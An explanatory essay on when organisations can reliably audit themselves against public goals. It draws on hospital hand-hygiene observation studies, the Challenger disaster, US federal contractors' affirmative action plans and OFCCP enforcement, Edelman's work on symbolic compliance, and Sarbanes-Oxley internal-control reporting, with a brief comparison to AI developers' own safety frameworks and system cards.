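# Can organisations audit themselves against public goals, and when are external mandates needed?

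## What a self-audit is and what it must achieve

A self-audit is an organisation's own check of whether it meets a standard, whoever wrote the standard. Factories measure their own emissions, employers compare what they pay women and men, and AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities. Often the standard serves a public goal, an outcome wanted for people outside the organisation, such as clean air, safe care or equal opportunity. Governments rely on these checks because no inspectorate has enough staff to watch every workplace. How far to trust the checks, and when governments should require more, are partly empirical questions.

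Hospitals check hand hygiene by sending observers round the wards to count how often staff clean their hands at the five moments when the World Health Organization says they should. At one large Saudi hospital, the usual count found that staff failed to do so at 12.9% of those moments. *Non-compliance of hand hygiene using covert and overt methodology among healthcare workers* compares this figure with a covert count of 6,580 moments in 28 parts of the hospital, which found failures at 54.1%. The gap was widest just before aseptic tasks, the procedures in which germs can get straight into the body, where the failure rate was 5.6% in the usual count and 68.5% in the covert one.

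The two Saudi counts may have covered different shifts and staff, which could explain some of the gap between them. To address this problem, *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* matched 3,047 openly observed moments to comparable covert ones. Staff cleaned their hands at 78% of the openly observed moments and 55% of the covertly observed ones. This gap is smaller than the Saudi one but still large, and it probably has more than one cause. People behave better when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect), but most of the open observers were nurses, who may mark colleagues more kindly, while most of the covert observers were medical students.

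Hospital workers involved in the audits called the recorded rates artificially high in interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*. One said that as an observer "you pretty soon get tagged", and another described a nurse getting up to warn a room full of colleagues that the observers had arrived.

### Who sets the standard, who checks, who sees the result

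Several neighbouring terms are easy to mix up with self-audit. Three questions separate them.

| Term | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | Anyone, including the organisation | The organisation | Whomever the organisation chooses |
| Internal audit | Anyone, including the organisation | A unit inside the organisation, separate from the managers it checks | The board |
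| Self-certification | Usually an outsider | The organisation, which then declares that it complies | Regulators or customers, who often see only the declaration |
| Self-reporting | Usually an outsider | The organisation | A regulator or the public |
| Attestation | Usually an outsider | Management first, then an outside auditor who signs an opinion on management's assessment | Whoever receives management's assessment |
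| Third-party audit | Anyone | A body that is neither the organisation nor its regulator | The client, and others if the contract or the law says so |
| External mandate | A legislature or regulator, or a body that the law names | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

The hand-washing count is a self-audit against an outsider's standard. It would be an internal audit if a separate unit in the hospital repeated the count and reported the figures to the board, bypassing the ward managers. The hospital would be self-certifying if it signed a form declaring that it meets the hand-hygiene standard, and self-reporting if it sent its failure rate to the health ministry. In an attestation, an outside auditor gives a signed opinion on whether the hospital's 12.9% figure is right. A third-party auditor might ignore that figure and send its own observers.

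An external mandate is a legal duty to publish, to follow a standard, to submit to an audit or to obtain approval. The law can also order an organisation to audit itself. The American military did something similar with its suppliers' equipment, as *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) recounts. Military electronics failed so often that an advisory group on reliability was set up in 1952. By 1965 the Department of Defense had made a programme of reliability engineering compulsory alongside design and production, with engineers still doing the testing themselves.

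How well internal audit works depends on whom the auditors answer to. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office holds that evaluators at international lenders such as the World Bank count as independent only if they sit outside the management structure and do not report to the head of the institution. This independence is necessary but may not achieve much by itself, because a board gets little from it if it does not read the findings. According to a text that the American Evaluation Association published in 2025, the people who receive the reports need the competence, information and attention span to hold managers to account.

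AI developers have their own versions of these documents. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card is a report the developer publishes with a model, giving its own test results and risk judgements. The developer writes the standard in the framework and reports its own results in the system card, so the same company can appear in the first two columns of the table and decide much of what goes into the last.

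### The five steps

Any self-audit that is supposed to improve something has to get through five steps:

1. Standard: someone decides what counts as a fault.
2. Detection: someone looks, and finds the faults that exist.
3. Grading: someone judges how serious each fault is.
4. Reporting: the finding reaches people who can act on it, inside the organisation or outside.
5. Correction: those people fix the fault, and it stays fixed.

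The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how an organisation can do well at the start of this list and fail later. Landau and Chisholm rely mainly on newspaper reports, above all a *New York Times* interview with the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss. The standard was clear, because the seals in the booster rockets, the O-rings, were not supposed to erode. NASA, the American space agency, also detected erosion after earlier flights. The grading failed, because managers dismissed the erosion, and a deputy manager at the responsible NASA centre put the chance of a catastrophic booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Feynman said that officials were "making up numbers not based on experience", and Landau and Chisholm put the real figure nearer 1 in 1,000. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol asked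 for a postponement because of the seals. Their warning never reached the NASA official who took the final decision, so nobody corrected the problem, and the seals failed.

Reporting can break down even when nobody orders people to hide things. Landau and Chisholm repeat a story from Tom Wicker of the *New York Times*. During the Vietnam War, the *Times* reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue. Secretary of State Dean Rusk telephoned the American consul there, who denied it. Some weeks later the consul told Wicker that the report had been true. He had denied it because he gathered from the way Rusk asked that Rusk did not want it to be true.

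These are single cases, and authors pick such cases because they are vivid. But *Challenger* fits a wider pattern. *Problems in dealing with problems*, an analysis of 54 British public inquiries from 1990 to 2020, divides dealing with a problem into identifying it, interpreting it and acting on it, which roughly correspond to detection, grading and correction. In the failures the inquiries examined, malfunctions at all three stages let the original problems grow. Governments hold public inquiries after things have gone badly wrong, so the 54 cases don't show how often organisations catch their problems in time.

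A little arithmetic shows why one weak step matters so much. Take the standard as given, and suppose that detection, grading, reporting and correction each succeed for 80% of faults, independently of one another. Then the organisation fixes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of its faults, or about 41%. This is an illustration; nobody measured the 80%. But it has some consequences that are easy to miss:

- Perfect detection, with the other three steps unchanged, raises the total only to 51%.
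- To fix 80% of all faults, the organisation needs each step to work almost 95% of the time.
- If three steps work 95% of the time and reporting works 20% of the time, the organisation fixes about 17% of its faults.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. If every step handles the same easy faults and loses the same awkward ones, the total could be as high as 80%. If each step loses a different fifth of the faults, the total falls to 20%. So 41% is towards the middle of the range for steps that each look good on their own.

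The standard is not a factor in the multiplication because it determines what the audit measures. A hospital could score perfectly on hand hygiene and still infect patients with badly sterilised instruments if nobody had written a standard for sterilising them.

A self-audit is reliable if its verdict matches what a competent outsider with full access would find, and if the organisation then fixes the faults. The Saudi hospital's usual count fails the first test by a wide margin, if the covert count is a fair stand-in for the outsider's. An organisation can also pass one test and fail the other. It might list its faults honestly but not fix them, or fix them but tell the public there were none. Fixing faults in secret does less harm at first, but outsiders then cannot tell the organisation apart from one that found nothing because it never looked.

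### The case for letting organisations check themselves

Insiders know more than outside inspectors. The Thiokol engineers knew about the seals before any inspector could have, and understood what cold weather might do to them. A regulator who wanted to know as much would have had to hire people like those engineers and give them the same access.

Insiders can also act sooner. Landau and Chisholm cite the mathematician John von Neumann on the need to detect errors as they occur and isolate the faulty part quickly, since a fault gets harder to trace once it has spread through a system. NASA ignored this with the shuttle's main engine. It assembled the engine before testing the components, so each failed part put an entire engine at risk. Only someone on site can test a component before assembly, because an inspector who comes once a year sees the finished engine.

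A self-audit can also cover more than an external inspection. In the hospital study with matched observations, 131 observers recorded 31,522 moments for hand cleaning between October 2012 and December 2013. A visiting inspector would see far fewer. A self-audit need not cost much either, because a hospital can use people it already has. *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013) describes a year-long programme across National Taiwan University Hospital in which medical students served as the covert observers. A hospital that wants to know its true rate of hand cleaning can get much closer to it by changing who observes and whether staff know they are being observed.

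These arguments all concern what an organisation can find, and do not show that it will want to look or that it will record what it finds.

### Why evaluation and organisation pull against each other

The classic statement of doubt about self-evaluation is "The Self-Evaluating Organization", a 1972 essay by the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that became a chapter of his book *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (reissued in 2018). By his own account, he began by believing that organisations should evaluate themselves more and ended up surprised that any do.

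For Wildavsky, a self-evaluating organisation would use its own analysis to alter or abolish its own programmes. It would compare what it does with what it is for, and be ready to change its objectives as well as its methods. But an organisation is built around particular programmes and the people they serve, and changing a programme always places a burden on someone. Wildavsky gave a whole section of the chapter to the question of who bears it. If an organisation splits into a part that evaluates and a part that administers, the burden falls on the lower levels. The organisation can also try to shift the burden to other organisations. The managers who run the programmes grow impatient with evaluators, who seldom deliver an answer when it would be useful. Wildavsky still favoured a little more evaluation rather than a little less.

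Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues (2004), in *Towards the self evaluating organization*, ran the first statistical test of this model on public organisations. Six factors drawn from the essay together explained 46% of the variation in the amount of self-evaluation. Organisations did more of it where leaders supported it and employees took part, and less where many sub-units were evaluating at once. So the tension Wildavsky described is not a fixed law, and leadership seems to matter, though the correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. The test also measured only how much organisations evaluated, not whether their conclusions were correct.

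Wildavsky was mostly worried about evaluations of whether a programme should exist. A hospital that finds poor hand hygiene has to retrain staff and perhaps move some sinks, but it does not have to close. His argument should therefore apply less to routine checks against a settled standard, and most strongly where an honest answer would stop a product or end a programme.

It is also difficult for one self-audit to serve both staff who need to learn from it and outsiders who need to hold them to account. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Learning from Evaluation* gives several reasons why self-evaluations at the Bank produce so little learning: they come too late, their evidence is sometimes weak, and assigning and validating ratings distracts from the substance. It argues that the underlying problem is that accountability has taken priority over learning. This is a judgement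 from experience, not a measurement, but it is plausible, because outsiders need a grade to hold anyone to account, and the grade gives staff a reason to make the evidence look better than it is.

Martin Landau, Wildavsky's colleague at Berkeley, was more hopeful. His article "On the Concept of a Self-Correcting Organization" (1973) applied the techniques of science to public organisations, and his later paper with Chisholm explains what this requires. Scientists do not accept a claim until it has survived determined criticism. An organisation's plans also rest on factual assumptions, so they need the same treatment, and the authority of whoever is in charge is no substitute. Landau and Chisholm's remedy, which they call "institutionalizing disappointment", is to assume that every plan has faults and give independent experts the job of finding them before they do damage. In one standard method,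 reviewers go through a system part by part, identify how each part could fail, and grade the effect on the whole.

Landau and Chisholm's main evidence is the contrast between NASA's Apollo moon programme and its later shuttle programme. During Apollo, a special unit outside the line of command reviewed every critical decision, including the decision to launch. For the shuttle, NASA set out to hold down costs and stay out of the news, and it cut back the parallel designs and independent tests that had protected Apollo. The contrast is suggestive, but it comes from a single agency, which they chose with hindsight. Apollo also had a disaster, a fire on the ground in 1967 that killed three astronauts. Landau and Chisholm admire NASA's head for admitting the agency's error and changing how it got information from the field.

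Landau's remedy concedes more to Wildavsky than it first appears to. The critics have to be independent of the people whose work they criticise, so the organisation is already some way from simply checking itself. Someone at the top also has to want the bad news. Landau and Chisholm's favourite example of this is professional football, where coaches go over film of every game, including the ones they won, looking for mistakes, though no law requires it. In the 1985 season the balance of lost and captured balls matched the result in 51 of the 56 sets of wins and losses that Landau and Chisholm cite, so the mistakes plainly matter. But a team that misjudges its own mistakes loses the next game in public, and the coach may lose his job. When a nurse doesn't wash her hands, the patient suffers, perhaps days later, and the infection is hard to trace back to that moment.

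## How employers audit themselves for equal opportunity

Unfair hiring is hard to trace because a rejected applicant seldom learns who got the job or why, and an employer can usually give some reason for any single decision. An employer that wants to check itself therefore has to look at many decisions together and compare them with what fair treatment would have produced. For decades the US government told its contractors in detail how to do this.

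US employers took on equal opportunity duties when they accepted federal contracts. In 1941 President Roosevelt barred defence contractors from discriminating by race, colour, creed or national origin. In 1965 President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 extended the ban to more contractors and added a duty to take "affirmative action" to give employees and applicants equal opportunity. By 2016 this order and two related laws covered about 200,000 workplaces and one in four US workers, according to *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

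### Turning equal opportunity into a number

Employers cannot measure equal opportunity directly, but they can compare their workforce with the pool of qualified people from which they recruit. eCFR's *Affirmative Action Programs* (2000), the federal rules for contractors, assumes that without discrimination the workforce will come to resemble that pool over time. The comparison can overstate discrimination if men and women want different jobs, and understate it if earlier discrimination in schools and training shaped the pool.

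A contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write an affirmative action plan for each workplace within 120 days of the contract's start and update it every year. The rules prescribed the method of analysis. A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires only a "reasonable self analysis" in the plans it covers and leaves the method to the employer.

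The contractor began with a profile of its workforce. One version, the workforce analysis, listed every job title in each department from the lowest paid to the highest, with the number of men, women and members of each racial group in each job. This would show whether a department employed many women but mostly in its lowest-paid jobs.

It then combined jobs with similar content, pay and opportunities into groups. Suppose one group at a company consists of 300 data analysts and 200 software engineers, and women hold 110 of these 500 jobs, or 22%.

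The company next estimated availability, the percentage of women among the qualified people it could employ in that group. It had to consider both people with the right skills in the area where it could reasonably recruit and its own employees it could promote, transfer or train. The rules weighted the figure for each job by the company's current mix of jobs. If women make up 40% of the available analysts and 15% of the available engineers, and the group is 60% analysts and 40% engineers, the estimate for the whole group is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%.

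The company then compared the two percentages. If women's share of the jobs was lower than "would reasonably be expected" from their availability, it had to set an annual placement goal at least equal to the availability figure, here 30%. It did the same for minorities, usually with a single goal for all minority groups. Setting a goal was not an admission of discrimination. The rules expressly forbade quotas, and a goal did not allow the company to prefer anyone because of race or sex or to hire a less qualified person.

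Even a company that meets such a goal changes slowly. If 100 of the 500 employees leave in a year, 22 of them women, and women fill 30 of the vacancies, women's share of the workforce rises from 22% to 23.6%.

The contractor also had to examine applications, hires, promotions, departures and pay for disparities. Suppose the company filled those 100 vacancies with only 20 women. If every hire were an independent draw from a pool that is 30% women, the number of women hired would average 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. The shortfall of 10 is about 2.2 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce 20 or fewer women a little under 2% of the time. Analysts commonly consider chance an implausible explanation for a gap of two standard deviations or more, so they would flag this result. That threshold is a statistical convention and is not in the rules on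 comparing a workforce with its availability.

The flag doesn't identify the cause. If women were also 20% of the applicants, the company chose even-handedly among them and needs to find out why so few women applied. If women were 30%, it should look at its tests and interviewers.

The employer makes most of the estimates itself, and small choices can decide whether it finds a problem:

| Case | Women expected | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
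|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hires, 20 women, availability 30% | 30 | 4.58 | 2.18 |
| Same hires, availability 29% | 29 | 4.54 | 1.98 |
| Same hires, availability 25% | 25 | 4.33 | 1.15 |
| Same hires split into four groups of 25, with 5 women in each | 7.5 per group | 2.29 | 1.09 per group |
| 1,000 hires, 200 women, availability 30% | 300 | 14.49 | 6.90 |

Lowering the availability estimate by one percentage point brings the shortfall under two standard deviations. The rules forbade contractors to draw their recruitment area so as to exclude women or minorities, and made them explain the area they chose. But slightly old census data could cause a one-point error without any cheating. Splitting the same hires into four groups also removes the flag. The test is also weak for small employers. A company that hires ten people from this pool would reach a shortfall of two standard deviations only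 if it hired no women.

### Who saw the result

The rules also required what they called an internal audit and reporting system, with four tasks:

1. Monitor the records of all hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal decisions.
2. Report internally, on a schedule, how far the organisation was meeting its equal opportunity objectives.
3. Review the results with all levels of management.
4. Tell top management how well the programme was working and recommend improvements.

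The contractor had to name an official to run the programme, with enough authority and access to top management to make it work. The results of this self-audit went to managers, but the rules did not require anyone to take them to the board, so it fell short of internal audit in the strict sense. Where the analysis found a problem, the contractor also had to have a programme to correct it that went beyond the procedures that had already failed.

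On paper, the plan covered every step from setting a standard to making corrections. Contractors did not have to publish it, unlike the results of later schemes such as pay gap reporting, but the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), part of the Labor Department, had a right to see it. The OFCCP could not penalise a contractor merely for missing a goal. It had to judge whether the contractor had made a good-faith effort. This was sensible, because a penalty for missing a goal would have turned the goal into a quota. But it also meant that a contractor could protect itself by documenting its efforts, whatever their results.

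Most contractors could expect never to be evaluated. OFCCP evaluated 2,345 workplaces in fiscal year 2015. GAO puts this at about 2% of the workplaces under OFCCP's jurisdiction, although with 200,000 such workplaces it is nearer 1%. Even at 2% a year, a workplace would be evaluated once every 50 years on average. The number of evaluations had fallen by 47% since 2010, while OFCCP lost staff and made each evaluation more thorough.

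OFCCP usually warned a workplace that an evaluation was coming, then sent a letter asking for the plan within 30 days. In 2015 close to 85% of the workplaces under evaluation missed that deadline. Some had extensions, and others may have had a plan but sent it late, so the figure doesn't show that 85% had no plan. Still, these employers were supposed to keep an up-to-date plan on file, so 30 days should have been enough to send it. OFCCP couldn't check whether the tens of thousands of contractors it wasn't evaluating had written a plan. GAO suggested that contractors could submit their plans electronically or certify that they had updated them, though the second option would still have relied on employers to report on themselves.

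OFCCP found no violation in 83% of its 2015 evaluations and found discrimination in 32 of them, about 1%. These results are weak evidence that most contractors treated people fairly. OFCCP did not pick workplaces at random or by risk, and could sort its list alphabetically or by contract value, for example, so GAO warned against generalising from the results. Only a quarter of the evaluations included a visit. In the rest, officers relied largely on documents the contractor supplied.

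OFCCP settled 99% of the violations it found through agreements in which the contractor promised remedies. One social services organisation had no system for tracking applicants, hires, promotions and dismissals, and had to agree to build one. Without those records, it could not have done even the simple calculation about the 100 hires.

### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of how employers respond to laws like these. Her 1992 article "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" starts with the vagueness of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act outlawed discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, according to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, much as AI developers now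 do when they write their own safety frameworks. Edelman also pointed out that the law focused more on procedure than on results and was weakly enforced.

In these conditions, she argued, employers create visible structures such as an equal opportunity office, an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure. Symbolic compliance means adopting structures that look like compliance, whether or not they advance the goal. It doesn't require cynicism, since a personnel manager can sincerely believe in a grievance procedure that employees are afraid to use.

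Dobbin and Sutton (1998) studied the histories of 279 organisations and found that changes in the law on equal opportunity, workplace safety and benefits led employers to create departments to manage compliance. Over time, middle managers stopped connecting these departments with public policy and justified them in purely economic terms. The study does not show whether the departments did any good.

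Edelman's first problem affected the contractors' plans less than it affected most equal opportunity measures, because the availability estimate gave contractors a number to meet. The other two problems applied fully, since OFCCP judged contractors on their effort and seldom checked on them.

Edelman extended the argument to the courts, most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). Her theory of "legal endogeneity" holds that a law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. For example, employers adopt a grievance procedure, and their lawyers assure them that it will protect them from liability. The procedure becomes so common that people see it as the mark of a responsible employer. The employers' lawyers then present it in court as evidence of fairness, and judges accept it, so employers have in effect written part of the standard by which the courts judge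 them.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring when the judge treated the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Deference became more common over the period, and was most likely when the employee lacked power or when the case depended on something a judge cannot observe, such as the employer's intent.

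*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up using the same data, gives examples, including *Leopold v. Baccarat*, in which an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and contained no promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

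Other judges looked more closely, as in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, where a woman said she had lost a promotion because of her sex. The company cited its rule against nepotism, since her husband worked there. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, that nobody had mentioned it to her before she complained, and that her promotion wouldn't have broken it.

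In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred to employers' policies or procedures in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. In Krieger and colleagues' main statistical model, each policy or procedure to which a judge deferred was associated with about two-thirds lower odds that the employee would win anything. For an employee with an average chance of 43%, that would lower the chance to about 20%. The reduction was only slightly larger for a policy that the judge had examined and found adequate.

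Causation is harder to establish, because a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy to make the opinion look better. Krieger and colleagues offer two replies. The link was stronger among liberal judges, who have less reason to look for excuses to rule against employees. It also held when employers asked for judgment without a trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. These replies address deliberate excuse-making fairly well, but they are less convincing where the employee's case was weak. A judge who sees little evidence of discrimination has little reason to test the employer's policy, and the employee would probably have lost anyway.

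Some experimental evidence suggests that the policies themselves sway people. Krieger and colleagues cite work by Kaiser and others (2013) in which participants read descriptions of imaginary organisations. When a description mentioned diversity programmes, white and male participants thought the organisation treated women and minorities fairly, even if the description also included facts showing that the organisation had disadvantaged them. The participants were not judges, but judges are probably susceptible too.

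### Which measures changed who got the jobs

*Best practices or best guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) found that it matters a good deal which offices and policies an employer chooses, which implies that they are not all merely symbolic. The study used federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to compare three approaches. The first made particular people responsible for diversity, through affirmative action plans, specialised managers or committees. The second aimed to reduce managers' bias through training and feedback. The third aimed to reduce the isolation of women and minority workers through networking and mentoring.

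Making someone responsible for the results produced the broadest gains in the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men. Networking and mentoring had modest effects, and training and feedback had the least effect. Training and networking were more effective in workplaces where someone was responsible for the results.

This is the main reply to a sweeping version of Edelman's argument, and she accepted much of the reply. In a 2015 paper, she, Krieger and Best wrote that goals for which an organisation is held accountable raise the numbers of women and minorities in management, while training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes do little and may do harm. A manager who has to explain the 20 women among 100 hires to the chief executive has a reason to find out what happened, whereas a training course makes no one in particular responsible for that figure.

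The evidence is limited because employers chose these measures themselves, and one that appoints a diversity manager may already have decided to change. Researchers can use three decades of data to compare a workplace with its own past, which helps account for lasting differences between workplaces but not for a decision to change made just before the appointment. The share of women and black people in management is also an imperfect measure of equal opportunity, because it can rise while an employer still treats some applicants unfairly.

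Outside pressure also mattered, and its effect depended on its form. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) found that government compliance reviews had stronger and more lasting effects on the diversity of management than discrimination lawsuits did. They argue that a review makes an employer change its routines, while a lawsuit mainly makes discrimination more expensive. An employer that is sued can pay a settlement and carry on as before. After a review, it may have to change how it advertises jobs or records decisions, and the new routine then applies to every later vacancy.

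The economist Conrad Miller found a similar persistence in "The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action" (2017). He followed workplaces as they became, and later stopped being, federal contractors subject to affirmative action rules. The black share of employees grew after a workplace became a contractor and kept growing after it stopped being one. Miller argues that the rules had pushed employers to improve how they screened applicants. Employers have little reason to drop a better screening method when the rules no longer apply.

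Although OFCCP reached so few workplaces in a year, these results suggest that some employers gave a manager the job of making their plan work, while others wrote a plan and forgot it. The plans could therefore have had a real effect on average even if many were symbolic. A regulator or judge could not have told the two kinds apart just by checking that a plan existed.

### After the order

Revoking Executive Order 11246 removed the duty to write these plans for race and sex. On 16 June 2026 the eCFR still carried the rules in full, including the workforce analysis, the goals and the internal audit. But the sanctions they mention were authorised by that order, so the rules can no longer be enforced.

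Congress created the other main duties, so a president cannot repeal them by order. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still forbids discrimination by contractors and other employers. Two laws from the 1970s set out contractors' obligations towards disabled people and certain veterans. According to GAO, the 2013 rules under these laws required certain contractors to compare their workforce with a goal for disabled employees and to set annual hiring benchmarks for veterans. The disability rules in the eCFR also call for an audit and reporting system, so self-auditing survived for groups that the order did not cover.

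An employer can still compare its hires by race and sex with the available pool, but the order no longer requires it to. Miller's findings suggest that some employers will keep the better recruitment methods they developed under the rules. But in 2025 every contractor left the system at once, whereas the workplaces he studied left one at a time, while the system continued, and might return to it with their next contract.

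## Finding and grading one's own faults

A federal contractor could remove a shortage of women from its own analysis by lowering one estimate by a percentage point, and usually nobody repeated the calculation. In US company accounting, however, outside auditors often test the same financial controls as managers, so researchers can compare what each found and how serious each thought it was.

### Two checks on the same controls

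Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers the internal controls that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment may not also record it. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains that Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess these controls each year and publish their verdict, and that Section 404(b) also requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and provide an attestation.

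Both sides have to grade the faults they find. The mildest grade is a control deficiency. A significant deficiency is serious enough to bring to the board's audit committee. A material weakness, the worst grade, leaves a reasonable possibility that a large error will get into the published accounts unnoticed. Managers who know of even one material weakness cannot call the controls effective, but they do not have to publish the milder faults.

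Much therefore depends on the grade, which is a judgement about errors that may never happen. If a company lets one clerk both approve and record payments, that is plainly a deficiency. Whether it is a material weakness depends on how large the payments are and whether anyone else would notice a false one, and two honest people could disagree about that.

Some companies are exempt from the second check. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, repeatedly postponed Section 404(b) for those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. According to GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), this covered about 5,500 companies, or 61% of all public companies. In 2012 Congress also exempted "emerging growth companies", which are mostly young, for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with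 annual revenue under $100 million. Managers at all these companies still have to assess their own controls, so researchers can compare companies that only audit themselves with companies that also have an attestation.

### Who found the faults

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used samples from several audit firms to see who had discovered each deficiency in 2004 and 2005, the first years of the new system. Auditors had found 72% of the deficiencies, according to *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls*, a summary from Bentley University, where both worked. When managers found a deficiency, they often rated it less severe than the auditor did. Many companies that received a clean opinion still had numerous deficiencies, because only those with the most severe rating prevent a clean opinion.

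The 72% probably makes managers look worse than they were. They were new to the task, and some may have found and fixed faults before the auditor could record them. They may also have searched less hard because they knew an auditor would follow. On the other hand, nobody could count the faults that both the managers and the auditor missed.

The difference in grading is also ambiguous, because auditors have interests too. An auditor who passes a bad control may be blamed if the accounts turn out to be wrong, but has little to lose by grading a control harshly. Bedard and Graham's comparison shows that auditors consistently graded more harshly than the organisations did, but not which side was right.

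Later events can sometimes show whether a company assessed its own controls correctly. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct published accounts and whose errors could only have got through because of weak controls. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the original accounts, and the rest had called their controls effective. The share disclosing a weakness fell over the years.

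These reports carried the auditor's opinion as well as the managers' assessment, so both checks had failed. Similarly, in a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, auditors had given a warning at 34% of the companies that later corrected their accounts, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. At the other 66%, the auditor had approved the controls and changed the opinion only after the problem became public. Warnings were no more common before outright fraud. In another study GAO reviewed, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds, or 28%.

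All these samples start from failures, which makes the record look worse than it is. A company that reported a weakness and fixed it before it led to wrong accounts would not be included. A company that has just corrected its accounts is also under pressure to say its controls were weak, even if the weakness would have been hard to see beforehand. Rice and Weber warn that their findings may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a correction.

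Their comparisons within the sample are harder to explain away, since every company in it had a weakness to report. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed to raise outside money, if they were large, or if they paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. They were more likely to report one if the auditor put in more effort, or if the managers or the auditor had recently changed. More effort probably helps find faults. A newcomer may be only as skilled as their predecessor, but doesn't have to admit having missed the weakness last year.

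Admitting a weakness could also harm a company. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu studied 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News (2015), 134 of them, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the correction. The figure was probably higher in the earlier sample because it included only companies with errors that Rice and Weber could link to weak controls.

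Companies that had reported weaknesses in their controls were more likely to be penalised, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of the study. Rice and her colleagues think this is because managers who have admitted to weak controls cannot easily claim later that they knew nothing. Companies that reported weaknesses may also have made worse errors, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, the study would give a finance director no reason to be strict when assessing the company's own controls.

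### What happened without the auditor

If auditors find so many of the faults, companies that only assess themselves should be missing more of them. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimated two costs at companies that appeared to have weak controls but had reported effective ones. Operating performance was $719 million lower because these companies had not fixed their faults, and a $935 million fall in their market value was delayed because they had not reported honestly.

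freewritings.law (2018), a law blog that summarised the study, reports less dramatic underlying rates. About 9.3% of the exempt companies that claimed effective controls had ineffective ones, and an auditor's attestation lowers that rate to 5.8%, a reduction of a little over a third.

The two costs should not simply be added together. A delayed fall in market value is mostly a transfer from investors who overpaid for the shares in the meantime to the people who sold to them. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, but it rests on estimates of which companies had misreported, and a company with hidden control problems may also have had other troubles that hurt its performance. Still, as Ge and colleagues point out, shareholders of all exempt companies share the savings, while the costs fall on the shareholders of a small fraction of them.

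McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019, revised 2024) came to a more favourable view of exemption in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*. The SEC's 2020 change removed the attestation requirement for companies just below $100 million in revenue but not for similar companies just above it, so the researchers compared how the two groups changed. They found no evidence that the exempt group had more material weaknesses or misstatements, or that its profits relied more on unusual accounting adjustments. Exempt companies rarely chose to buy the auditor's opinion.

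There are several ways to reconcile the two results. One is that the harm is real but concentrated in a few companies. If removing the auditor adds three or four false reports per hundred companies, most companies will be unaffected and the average may hardly change. We would then expect to find "no evidence of a decline" even if a few companies got much worse.

The companies also differed. Most in Ge and colleagues' study had never had an attestation, whereas those in the 2020 experiment had recently been through several and kept the controls they had built. For this reason, the SEC expects any effect on controls to be gradual under the wider exemption it proposed in 2026. It also notes that weak controls may not lead to corrected accounts at companies with very little revenue, such as a biotechnology firm that has not yet sold a product.

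Reported weaknesses are also a poor measure of actual ones when the people doing the reporting change. In an invented example, 10 in 100 companies have a material weakness, and managers and auditors together report 7 of them. Auditors then stop checking controls, controls slip, and the true number rises to 15. If managers alone report 40% of these, the count falls to 6. An analyst would see a slight improvement even though the number of weak companies had risen by half. This problem doesn't affect all of McCallen and colleagues' measures. Auditors still check the accounts at exempt companies, so misstatements may be discovered even if managers say nothing about the controls.

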